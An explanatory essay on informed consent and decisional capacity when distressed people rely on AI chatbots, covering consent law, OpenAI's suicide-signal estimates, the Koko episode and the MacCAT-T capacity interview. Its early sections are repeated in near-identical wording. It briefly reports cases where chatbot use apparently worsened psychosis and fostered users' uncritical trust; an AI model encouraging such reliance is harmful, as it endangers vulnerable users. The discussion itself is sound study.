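# Informed consent and decisional capacity when distressed people rely on AI systems

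## What is informed consent, and why has it become a question for chatbots?

Informed consent is the permission a person gives when they are capable of deciding, have learned and understood the important facts about a proposal, and are free to refuse. Doctors need it before they operate, psychotherapists before they begin treatment, and researchers before they enrol a volunteer. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to twentieth-century American court cases about a patient's right to know the risks of treatment, and to the aftermath of the Nuremberg trials, which exposed forced medical experiments in Nazi Germany.

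AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate a conversational reply to whatever a user types, have raised questions about informed consent in a setting the idea was not developed for. People write to these systems about panic, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and some act on the answers. No clinician is present and nobody has proposed a treatment, so it is unclear who should ask for consent or what the user would be consenting to.

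### The five elements

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation on the spine.

- Disclosure: the surgeon explains what the operation involves, what it may achieve, what could go wrong, and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing.
- Understanding: the patient grasps this and can restate it in their own words.
- Voluntariness: the patient decides free of coercion and manipulation, and could say no without losing other care.
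- Capacity, or decisional capacity in full: the patient is able to make this particular decision at this particular time. Clinicians look for four abilities (understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice).
- Authorisation: the patient actually gives the go-ahead, usually with a signature.

Understanding is an element of consent, while the ability to understand is part of capacity. A patient may have that ability and still not have understood, because the surgeon spoke unclearly or the form was nine pages long. The signature that hospitals keep on file is evidence of authorisation, but it is little evidence of anything else, including whether the patient understood.

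The psychologist and software developer Scott Wallace reports in *The Informed Consent Problem Nobody Is Talking About* that the American Psychological Association has a shorter list of three conditions: the person must have the information, be competent to receive it, and agree voluntarily. The longer list is more useful for chatbots because it separates what a company displays on a screen from what a user understands.

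Court cases on informed consent have mostly been about disclosure. For much of the twentieth century, doctors had to tell patients whatever other doctors customarily told them, so the profession in effect set its own standard. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a doctor must instead disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant in deciding on treatment. The patient in that case was a young man who was partly paralysed after a back operation. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a one per cent risk of paralysis. Many states adopted the new standard, while many others kept the old one.

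The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and her son suffered severe injuries during the delivery. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

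Neither ruling applies to chatbots, but the second half of the *Montgomery* test reveals an oddity in how chatbot companies inform users. A company writes one notice for hundreds of millions of people, even though the conversation below it may contain a great deal about what a particular user fears and is about to do.

### Distress, crisis and incapacity

Writing about chatbots and mental health often treats three conditions as one. One of them is distress, which is painful emotional arousal such as grief, dread, shame or panic. A distressed person may still have the capacity to make decisions, and usually nobody would think to question that capacity. For example, a woman who weeps through a conversation about her divorce can still decide whether to move out.

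A crisis is distress that overwhelms a person's ability to cope, sometimes with suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots at such moments, uses a similar definition and adds that self-injury and impaired functioning are common. Distress that exceeds a person's "coping capacity", as the paper puts it, does not necessarily remove their capacity to make decisions, though the phrase may suggest that it does. Someone who cannot get through the night alone may still understand what a crisis line is, what would probably happen on the call, and why they do not want to ring it. Others might think the refusal is a bad decision, but that alone does not mean the person lacks the capacity to make it.

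Incapacity is the lack of the abilities needed to make a particular decision, so a patient who cannot weigh up whether to leave hospital may still be able to decide whether the ward should telephone his sister. People can also lack capacity without being distressed. A man in a manic episode may be in excellent spirits while he gives away his savings, and a delirious patient may lie quietly and agree to everything.

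A company that treats every upset user as incapable takes decisions away from people who could make them, at a time when they may already feel that they control very little. But if it assumes that every adult who has clicked "accept" is capable, it will miss the minority who are not. Distress can also weaken understanding without eliminating it. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which distressed people found new information harder to process and were more inclined to take what they heard as an instruction, especially when it seemed to come from an authority. Such a person may well have capacity and still need a better explanation than a calm person would.

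### How people come to rely on a chatbot

Psychotherapy normally opens with a conversation about the therapy itself, which clinicians call role induction. The therapist explains how the relationship will work and how it differs from a friendship, describes the method and the reasons for it, and tells the client what to do if the therapy does not feel helpful. The therapist also explains the limits of confidentiality before the client discloses anything sensitive. According to Pendse and colleagues, consent in mental healthcare has become a continuing dialogue about needs and boundaries that begins with this conversation.

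Support from a chatbot usually has no clear beginning. Pendse and colleagues review several interview studies of people who use chatbots for support. In one, by Song and colleagues, no participant had first opened a chatbot for that purpose, and several had started with help on computer programming. Morrin and colleagues, who examined cases in which chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis, found that people began with everyday tasks, came to trust the system, and then moved on to personal questions, which they call a "progression from utility to pathology". Both samples are small, and the second consists of cases that went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how common this drift is among ordinary users, but they do show how it happens. Patients are given a consent form before treatment starts, and there is no equivalent point for a person who drifts from spreadsheets to marital trouble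 to suicidal thoughts.

The trust people build while using a chatbot for spreadsheets seems to carry over when they turn to it in distress. One participant in a study by Siddals and colleagues described the chatbot's output as "pure science" and said it was telling them the correct thing to do. A competent therapist would very likely correct this impression in the first session.

Other users are already in crisis when they first turn to a chatbot. The 53 American adults who wrote testimonies for Ajmani and colleagues had used one because they could not get professional help or feared burdening other people. Lack of access to care does not explain every case, though. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but hid them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist.

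There is a real argument for starting a chatbot conversation without explaining roles and limits. Pendse and colleagues concede that a chatbot's informality may lead some people to seek support they otherwise wouldn't, and that extra hurdles in other services have led more people to drop out. The explanation is a small hurdle, but it doesn't protect someone who leaves because of it and has nowhere else to go.

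### How many people

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, the company with the most users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in any one week, 0.15% of active users write messages containing explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. OpenAI gave no head count, but the newsletter Platformer applied that percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week.

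The user base has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the share. By late September the figure was 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the share had stayed at 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people a week, though this is an estimate from a year-old percentage rather than a measurement.

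OpenAI warned that the percentage might change materially as its methods improved, and explained in a footnote that measurement is difficult because even a good test for a rare condition flags many people who do not have it. Suppose the company's detection system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had expressed no suicidal intent. Those false alarms would come to about 0.05% of all users, a third of the published figure. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because it covers only explicit indicators and people often hint. I read the figure as roughly a million users, with a wide margin of error.

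## What is informed consent, and why has it become a question for chatbots?

Informed consent is the permission a capable person gives when they have learned and understood what matters about a proposal and are free to refuse. Doctors need it before they operate, psychotherapists before they begin treatment, and researchers before they enrol a volunteer. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, trace the idea to twentieth-century American court cases about a patient's right to know the risks of treatment, and to the aftermath of the Nuremberg trials, which exposed forced medical experiments in Nazi Germany.

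AI chatbots such as ChatGPT generate a conversational reply to whatever a user types. People write to them about panic, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and some act on the answers. The people who developed the idea of informed consent did not have this setting in mind. No clinician is present and nobody has proposed a treatment, so it is unclear who should ask for consent, or what the user would be consenting to.

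### The five elements

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation on the spine.

- Disclosure: the surgeon explains what the operation involves, what it may achieve, what could go wrong, and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing.
- Understanding: the patient grasps this and can restate it in their own words.
- Voluntariness: the patient decides free of coercion and manipulation, and could say no without losing other care.
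- Capacity, or decisional capacity in full: the patient is able to make this particular decision at this particular time. Clinicians look for four abilities (understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice).
- Authorisation: the patient actually gives the go-ahead, usually with a signature.

Understanding is both an element of consent and one of the abilities that make up capacity. A patient may be able to understand and still not have understood, because the surgeon mumbled or the form was nine pages long. The signature that hospitals keep on file is evidence of authorisation and very little else.

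The American Psychological Association has a shorter list of three conditions, according to *The Informed Consent Problem Nobody Is Talking About* by the psychologist and software developer Scott Wallace. The person must have the information, be competent to receive it, and agree voluntarily. The longer list is more useful for chatbots because it separates what a company displays on a screen from what a user understands.

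Courts have argued mostly about disclosure. For much of the twentieth century, a doctor had to tell patients whatever other doctors customarily told them, so the profession in effect set its own standard. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a young man was partly paralysed after a back operation, and his surgeon had not mentioned the roughly one per cent risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the customary rule and held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant in deciding. Many American states adopted that standard, while many others kept the old one.

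The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and her son suffered severe injuries during delivery. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

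Both rulings concern doctors, not software companies, but the second half of the *Montgomery* test highlights an oddity in how chatbot users learn about the product. A company writes the same notice for hundreds of millions of people, even though the conversation below it may contain a great deal about what a particular user fears and is about to do.

### Distress, crisis and incapacity

Writing about chatbots and mental health often fails to distinguish three conditions. The first is distress, which is painful emotional arousal such as grief, dread, shame or panic. It may leave a person's decisional capacity intact. A woman who weeps through a conversation about her divorce can still decide whether to move out.

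Crisis is distress that overwhelms a person's ability to cope, sometimes with suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in crisis, similarly describes distress that exceeds a person's "coping capacity". Coping capacity is different from the capacity to make decisions, though the shared word makes them easy to confuse. Someone who cannot get through the night alone may still know what a crisis line is, what would probably happen on the call, and why they do not want to ring it. Others might think the refusal a bad decision, but that alone does not mean the person lacks the capacity to make it.

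Incapacity means lacking the abilities needed to make a particular decision. It applies to that decision rather than to the person as a whole, so a patient who cannot weigh up whether to leave hospital may still be able to decide whether the ward should telephone his sister. People can also lack capacity without being distressed. A man in a manic episode may be in excellent spirits while he gives away his savings, and a delirious patient may lie quietly and agree to everything.

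A company that treats every upset user as incapable takes decisions away from people who could make them, at a time when they may already feel that they control very little. But if it treats every adult who has clicked "accept" as capable, it will miss those who are not. Distress can also weaken understanding without abolishing it. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which distressed people found new information harder to process and were more likely to take what they heard as an instruction, especially when it seemed to come from an authority. Such a person may well have capacity and still need a better explanation than a calm person would.

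### How people come to rely on a chatbot

Psychotherapy normally opens with a conversation about the therapy itself, which clinicians call role induction. The therapist explains what kind of relationship this will be and how it differs from a friendship, describes the method and the reasons for it, and tells the client what to do if the therapy doesn't feel helpful. The therapist also explains the limits of confidentiality before the client discloses anything sensitive. Pendse and colleagues describe consent in mental healthcare as a continuing dialogue about needs and boundaries, and role induction begins that dialogue.

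People sign a consent form before treatment starts, but chatbot use mostly has no such starting point. A person may drift from asking about spreadsheets to discussing marital trouble and then suicidal thoughts. In interviews by Song and colleagues, which Pendse and colleagues review, no participant had first opened a chatbot for mental health support, and several had started by getting help with programming. Morrin and colleagues examined cases in which chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis, and found that people began with everyday tasks, came to trust the system, and then moved on to personal questions. They call this a "progression from utility to pathology". These studies show how the drift happens, but they can't show how common it is among ordinary users, because the interviews were few and the psychosis cases all went badly.

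The trust people develop in a chatbot while using it for tasks like spreadsheets seems to carry over when they turn to it in distress. One participant in a study by Siddals and colleagues described the chatbot's output as "pure science" and said it was telling them what was correct to do. A competent therapist would very likely correct that impression in the first session.

Other users are already in crisis when they first turn to a chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues collected written testimony from 53 American adults, who commonly said they did so because they could not get professional help or feared burdening other people. Lack of access to professional help does not explain every case, though. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death but kept them from her parents,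 her best friend and her therapist.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving out role induction, the explanation of roles and limits. Pendse and colleagues concede that a chatbot's informality may lower the barrier to seeking support, and that extra hurdles in other services have led more people to drop out. Role induction adds a hurdle, though a low one, and a consent procedure does not protect people who leave because of it and have nowhere else to go.

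### How many people

The best-known estimate comes from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in any one week, 0.15% of active users write messages containing explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. OpenAI gave no head count, but the newsletter Platformer applied that share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week.

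The user base has since grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but did not update the 0.15% share. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of users at 1.2 billion by late September. If the share had not changed, that would be 1.8 million people a week, though this is a calculation from a year-old percentage and not a measurement.

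OpenAI warned that the percentage might change materially as methods improved. It explained in a footnote that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more people without it than with it. For example, if the company's detection system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had expressed no suicidal intent, those false alarms would come to about 0.05% of all users, a third of the published figure. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because it covers only explicit indicators and people often hint at suicidal intent.

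That figure also doesn't measure how many people chatbots have harmed, or how many lack capacity. Ajmani and colleagues note that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, and any service with a billion users will have many such people among them. A smaller figure in the same OpenAI release may matter more for capacity. About 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The release also estimated that 0.15% of users seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

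### The Koko episode

Consent became a public question before most people had used a chatbot for support. In 2023, critics alleged that Koko, a mental health technology company, had not obtained informed consent when it used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, to help write emotional support messages to about 4,000 people. Stephanie Hepburn reports in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that Koko's co-founder Rob Morris replied that AI assistance was opt-in for both the people who created the messages and those who received them.

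Morris could be right about this and the critics could still have a point, because opting in is authorisation but not necessarily informed consent. Whether it was informed depends on what the recipients read before they opted in, what they took "AI-assisted" to mean, and what state they were in when they agreed, since someone looking for comfort while in distress may accept almost any condition attached to it.

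John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Hepburn that the people behind such cases were trying to do good work, but that any deception by a mental health AI company damages trust in the whole field. He argued that people will not share what they are going through unless they know whether a person, a chatbot or both are on the other end. There is some support for this practical case for openness. Wallace cites a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot open about being a machine, who reported a bond comparable to that with a human therapist within three to five days. Woebot's openness evidently did not put these users off, but it did not keep them from forming a bond either, so telling people that they are talking to a machine may not prevent attachment.

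### Whether the medical idea fits at all

Wallace considers and rejects the objection that applying informed consent to chatbots is a category mistake. According to this objection, chatbots are consumer products, their makers do not sell them as therapy, and they carry disclaimers, which are fixed statements of their limits. Self-help books are also consumer products, and nobody asks their readers for informed consent. The objection adds that informed consent developed around an identified patient, an identified provider and a defined treatment, all of which may be missing when someone uses a chatbot.

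Wallace argues that obligations should depend on what a product does to its user, whatever its maker calls it. Unlike a book, a chatbot can reply, adapt to the user's mood and remember what they confided last week. The argument is persuasive as ethics but less so as law, where someone must owe the duty to inform. It is also awkward to apply to general-purpose systems. Wallace thinks the obligations are lighter for a scheduling assistant than for a companion that invites disclosure and builds trust over time, but ChatGPT can be both for the same person on the same day, so the obligations would have to change with the conversation.

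### Three things a user might be consenting to

A surgeon's patient consents to an operation, but a chatbot's user might be consenting to any of three things, and people who argue about "consent to AI" often don't specify which one they mean.

Data handling, the most familiar issue, covers what the company stores, who may read it, and whether the company trains future models on it. This consent problem also arises outside chatbots. As Hepburn recounts, the US Federal Trade Commission reached settlements with the telehealth platforms Cerebral and BetterHelp after charging them with passing users' health information to companies such as Facebook and Snapchat. Distressed chatbot users have an extra reason to care, because the company may act on what it reads. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user may need more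 support. A therapist would explain such an arrangement when discussing the limits of confidentiality.

Each time a chatbot gives advice, the user faces a separate decision about whether to act on it, which accepting the terms of service months earlier does not settle. Trying a breathing exercise carries almost no risk. Stopping a medicine because a chatbot's answer seemed to favour it could be dangerous, and the user would need to know that the system may be wrong and has not examined them. Because capacity is specific to each decision, the same person on the same evening might be able to make the first choice but not the second.

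Continuing emotional support is the hardest of the three to fit to the medical model, because the user may never make a decision. They come back once, then most nights, and at some point the chatbot has become their main source of comfort. By then they would want to know, among other things, how the arrangement might fail them. Hepburn found one such failure by accident in the days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. When she typed that she was suicidal, in crisis and in need of help right now, she got a notice that she had reached her message limit until one in the afternoon.

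## How do clinicians define and test decisional capacity?

A chatbot user's consent counts only if the user is able to decide. Doctors have to judge the same ability in patients. In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum (2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer whose surgeons recommend amputating her leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her own doctor, who has known her for 15 years, has seen her grow more confused over the past year and thinks she may be depressed. Appelbaum argues that she is entitled to refuse if she has four abilities, and that neither her confusion nor her possible depression is enough to determine whether she has them.

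### The four abilities

Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew the four abilities from American legal standards and described them in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988).

Expressing a choice is the simplest requirement. The patient must state a decision clearly and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it. A man whose stroke has left him unable to speak, nod or blink fails this requirement even if his mind is clear. A patient whose illness makes her reverse her decision every few hours may fail it too.

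Clinicians usually check understanding by asking the patient to restate the information. For example, a doctor explains to a man with a high fever that he needs his appendix out. When a nurse asks him what he was told, he says the doctor wants to listen to his heart. He lacks understanding for now, but may regain it once the fever comes down.

Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat what they had told her, including that they thought she might die, but she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. Appelbaum's patient has much the same condition and also refuses the operation. If she knows that she will probably die without it, she has the appreciation the other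 woman lacked.

A patient can disbelieve a doctor without failing to show appreciation. For example, a Christian Scientist may believe that only prayer can heal her. Clinicians do not count this against her capacity, because the belief comes from her religion and not from losing touch with reality. They therefore have to judge where a belief comes from as well as whether it is true, which is often the hardest part of an assessment.

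Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences in light of one's own aims. A patient with severely disorganised thinking might accurately describe an operation and a course of tablets, accept that he is ill, and firmly choose the operation. He might still be unable to explain what it would do for him that the tablets would not. Clinicians assess how the patient reached the choice, so someone who compares the options and picks the one her doctor thinks foolish still passes the reasoning test. Writers on capacity tend to leave the standard of reasoning vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is probably because a demanding standard would disqualify most ordinary adults.

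### A MacCAT-T interview

Physicians assess capacity unreliably when they don't use a structured method. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and judged whether each patient was competent. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving physicians specific legal standards to apply raised kappa to 0.46.

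Grisso, Appelbaum and Carolyn Hill-Fotouhi introduced their structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). It takes 15 to 20 minutes. The clinician describes the patient's disorder, asks the patient to restate the description, and explains again anything that is missing or wrong. The clinician then asks whether the patient agrees that this is what is wrong with them. Next, the clinician goes through the recommended treatment and its benefits and risks in the same way, and asks whether the patient thinks it might help them. After covering the alternatives, including no treatment, the clinician asks which option the patient prefers, why, and how it would affect everyday life, then asks for the choice again.

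Dornan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, gave the interview to patients in a secure psychiatric hospital in Ireland, who had to choose one of two antipsychotic drugs or no medication. The interviewers disclosed only 12 items of information, two advantages and two disadvantages for each of the three options.

Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. Understanding is scored from 0 to 6, with up to 2 points each for the disorder, the treatment, and the benefits and risks. The interviewer averages the items within each part, so fractional scores are common. Appreciation is scored from 0 to 4, with up to 2 points each for acknowledging the disorder and acknowledging that treatment might help. Reasoning is scored from 0 to 8, with up to 2 points each for mentioning consequences, comparing options, working out effects on daily life, and making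 a choice that follows from the reasons given. Expressing a choice earns up to 2 points.

Suppose a psychiatrist recommends an antidepressant to Daniel, a 34-year-old postman in hospital with severe depression. Daniel restates the diagnosis (2 points) and how the tablets work (2), and remembers all the side effects but only some of the benefits (1.5). He agrees that he is depressed (2). But he says the tablets cannot help him, because medicine only works on people who deserve to get better (0). He mentions nausea and drowsiness when explaining his refusal (2), compares the tablets only vaguely with going untreated (1), and thinks of one effect on his early-morning round (1). His refusal follows from what he has said (2), and he gives the same clear answer both times (2).

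The table compares his scores with thresholds from earlier research. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023) used these thresholds in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* to count how many of their patients had impaired abilities.

| Ability | Range | Daniel | Threshold in Olié and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | 2 | 3 |
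| Reasoning | 0–8 | 6 | 6 |
| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | 2 | none |

Adding the scales together is misleading. Daniel's total of 15.5 out of 20 looks respectable, and he is clear about almost everything, but his whole refusal rests on one false belief. Another patient who is a little hazy about everything could reach the same total with 4.5 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 5 for reasoning and 2 for choice. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) points out that a low score on a single scale may be enough to suggest incapacity.

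The interview has no official pass mark on the separate scales either. The scores don't reflect how difficult the decision is or what will happen if the patient gets it wrong, and they may not reflect what an answer is based on. If Daniel had doubted the tablets because he had already tried three antidepressants without success, his doubt would have been good evidence of appreciation. Appelbaum therefore wants assessors to combine the scores with everything else they know, including what relatives and nurses report. He also recommends assessing patients on at least two occasions, where possible, before concluding that they are incompetent.

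Trained interviewers agree closely on the scores. For the Greek version, agreement among three psychiatrists was at least 0.96 out of 1 on every scale. However, two of the three were listening to a recording of the third's interview, so the figure shows that they scored the same answers alike, not that a new interview would produce the same answers. Agreement also does not establish that the scores identify the right people. Appelbaum, who discloses that he receives fees from sales of the MacCAT-T manual, concedes that different instruments identify different patients as impaired and that there is no clear standard to check them against.

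### The test in English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the test used in England and Wales. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of the following: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding.

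The statute requires people to retain information, which Appelbaum and Grisso do not list as a separate ability, but someone who can retain it only briefly may still be able to decide. The statute does not name appreciation, which Appelbaum and Grisso do list. Some researchers think the word "use" covers appreciation, because people do not use information they do not accept, and treat "weigh" as another word for reasoning. British teams have used the MacCAT-T on that assumption, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus that the two tests are equivalent.

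The statutory test also requires that the inability result from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain", which may be temporary. A woman who cannot decide only because her brother is bullying her does not meet this condition. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a case about a man's capacity to decide to engage in sexual relations, the UK Supreme Court held that judges must first ask whether the person can make the decision and only then whether an impairment explains the inability. An assessor who infers from a diagnosis of schizophrenia that the patient cannot decide has skipped the first question.

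Anyone applying the test must follow three principles set out at the start of the Act. Assessors must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. They may not treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help, such as explaining things in simple language or with pictures. They may not find incapacity merely because a decision is unwise, although an unwise decision can still be a reason to look more closely.

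The duty to help may be the most useful of the three for distressed people. Appelbaum similarly advises clinicians that when fear or anxiety keeps a patient from taking in information, involving a trusted friend may be enough to let the patient decide competently. The judges in *JB* also warned against demanding more of people whose capacity is in doubt than of everyone else. Most adults make decisions without a refined analysis, so the law does not require one from a person under assessment.

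### One decision at one moment

Doctors once treated incapacity as a general condition that followed from a diagnosis. Under the official notes to the Act, capacity instead depends on whether the person can make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. American practice has moved the same way. Clinicians once used the mini-mental state examination, a short test in which patients say where they are and count backwards from 100 in sevens, to test capacity. Many still use it as a rough check for disorientation, but it includes no questions about the treatment on offer.

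Even for a single decision, a patient's abilities vary with the time of day and the setting. A woman with moderate dementia may be drowsy after a dose of medicine and alert before the next one, or more confused in front of a stranger than she is at home. A fair assessor tries to test her when and where she thinks most clearly.

A diagnosis is a poor substitute for assessing a person's capacity directly. In the original MacCAT-T study, 40 people recently hospitalized with schizophrenia or a related disorder scored worse on average for understanding and reasoning than 40 people without mental illness, but many of the patients did as well as the comparison group. People can also regain capacity while keeping the same diagnosis. In Dornan and colleagues' study, the treating psychiatrists considered 9 of the 37 patients unable to make a treatment choice at the first interview and 2 at the second,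 typically about six months later. A finding of incapacity from the first interview would have been out of date for most of those nine people by the second, though without an untreated comparison group, the study cannot show how much of the recovery came from treatment.

In a crisis, capacity may change within days or hours. In Greece, Bilanakis and colleagues interviewed patients within 72 hours of admission, and 38.5 per cent received full marks for appreciation. In the original study, which interviewed patients an average of 4.2 days after admission, 78 per cent did. Bilanakis and colleagues suggest that a few extra days of intensive treatment may explain the gap. That is plausible, though the two groups also differed in diagnosis and country.

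### The sliding scale

In 1985 the bioethicist James Drane proposed that the level of ability a patient needs should depend on what is at stake. For a safe and effective treatment, he thought the patient needed only to be aware of the situation and go along with the proposal. To refuse a life-saving treatment, the patient needed full appreciation and reasons they could explain. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the idea in *Deciding for Others* (1989), in which the required level of ability rises with the harm a mistaken choice would do to the patient. Appelbaum thinks courts behave this way in practice. In the amputation case he would require a relatively high level of performance, because the woman will probably die without the amputation.

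The disputed consequence is that a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose Margaret, who is 70, has pneumonia and is mildly confused. An antibiotic drip will very probably cure her, and without it she will probably die. Put her ability at 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, although no clinician could measure it so neatly. If she wrongly accepts the drip, she has a sore arm and perhaps a rash, so the threshold for accepting might be 3. If she wrongly refuses it, she dies, so the threshold for refusing might be 8. Margaret would then be competent to accept the drip but not to refuse it.

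Critics find this strange for two reasons. The first is that ability does not change with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the patient to a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, and whose skill is the same whether she is cooking breakfast or taking the entrance test for chef school. The second, more serious objection is that the asymmetry brings in the assessor's values. If Margaret says yes, she gets the drip. If she says no, someone else decides for her and she very probably gets it anyway, so her answer settles the matter only when it matches the doctor's. Someone also has to judge which option is more dangerous, and a Jehovah's Witness who believes that accepting blood would cut her off from God would consider the transfusion the greater risk.

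Buchanan and Brock reply that any threshold already involves values. A society that cared only about free choice would honour every patient's decision without assessing capacity. Societies assess capacity because they also want to protect people whose judgement is failing, so any threshold is a compromise between these two aims. When one answer puts the patient in far more danger than the other, it makes sense to set a different threshold for each. Defenders of this view can judge the danger by the patient's own interests as she understands them, in which case the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is not choosing the riskier option.

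This reply justifies the extra protection but does not fully answer the point about the omelette. The sliding scale is easier to defend as a rule about evidence. The chef school has good reason to watch the student cook more than once before relying on her, and doing so does not imply that her skill changes. Likewise, a doctor can look harder at a refusal that will kill the patient, because wrongly concluding that she has capacity would do so much harm. English law comes close to this position. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has no sliding scale, but its Code of Practice, quoted with approval in *JB*, makes understanding "even more important" when a decision could have serious or grave consequences. The Code dates from 2007, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes it as out of date in significant ways.

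Even as a rule about evidence, the sliding scale can miss patients who lack capacity, because doctors rarely assess patients who agree with them. Bilanakis and colleagues warn that apathetic psychiatric patients may go along with treatment without being capable of consenting to it. This does little harm if the advice is good, but if it is bad, agreeing is the risky choice and the threshold for it should be higher.

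### Emotion and values

The philosopher Louis Charland, who co-wrote the Stanford entry, argues that the four abilities are too intellectual. A creature without emotions would care about nothing and so have no basis for choosing, which suggests that emotion is part of the ability to decide and doesn't only interfere with it. A depressed patient, for example, may understand that a treatment is dangerous, know that the danger applies to her, compare the options correctly, and still not care what happens to her.

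Jacinta Tan and colleagues found a similar problem when they interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa. The women scored about as well on the MacCAT-T as healthy people do, but thinness mattered more to them than family, friends, education or staying alive. One said she had not really wanted to die, but "I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing". Tan and colleagues called such values pathological because they thought the illness produced them, unlike the unusual values of a Jehovah's Witness.

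A sample of ten people is enough to show that a patient can score well on the capacity test while her illness seems to determine her decision, but it is much harder to turn that finding into a rule for assessors. Psychiatrists define anorexia partly by an overwhelming desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains very little. If having this desire were enough to establish incapacity, every patient with the diagnosis would lose the right to refuse treatment, and clinicians would again be judging capacity by diagnosis. Assessors also lack a way to tell harmful emotional influences from helpful ones without first deciding whether they approve of the choice. Some writers worry that a test of emotion would count against autistic people, whose emotional responses may be unusual but who are able to decide.

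Defenders of the four abilities answer that appreciation already covers the troubling cases. A woman who is starving and believes that she is fat, or that starvation will not hurt her, has failed to recognise that the medical facts apply to her. An interviewer can establish this by pressing the question, without testing her emotions or values. This works well for patients with false beliefs, but some patients with anorexia know that they are dangerously thin. Tony Hope, who worked with Tan, compares their feeling of being fat to the way a stick looks bent in water. On his account, the feeling can drive a patient's choice even though the patient knows the feeling is wrong.

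The definition of appreciation could be broadened to cover these patients. Buchanan and Brock's richer version requires a person to be able to imagine what each possible future would feel like. But psychologists have found that most people are bad at predicting their own feelings, so this requirement would disqualify much of the population. Daniel fails the ordinary version because he believes that medicine cannot work on someone like him. If he had agreed that the tablets would probably work, but refused them because he no longer cared whether he got better, he would have scored 4 out of 4 on appreciation.

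## How often do depression, suicidal crisis and psychosis impair capacity?

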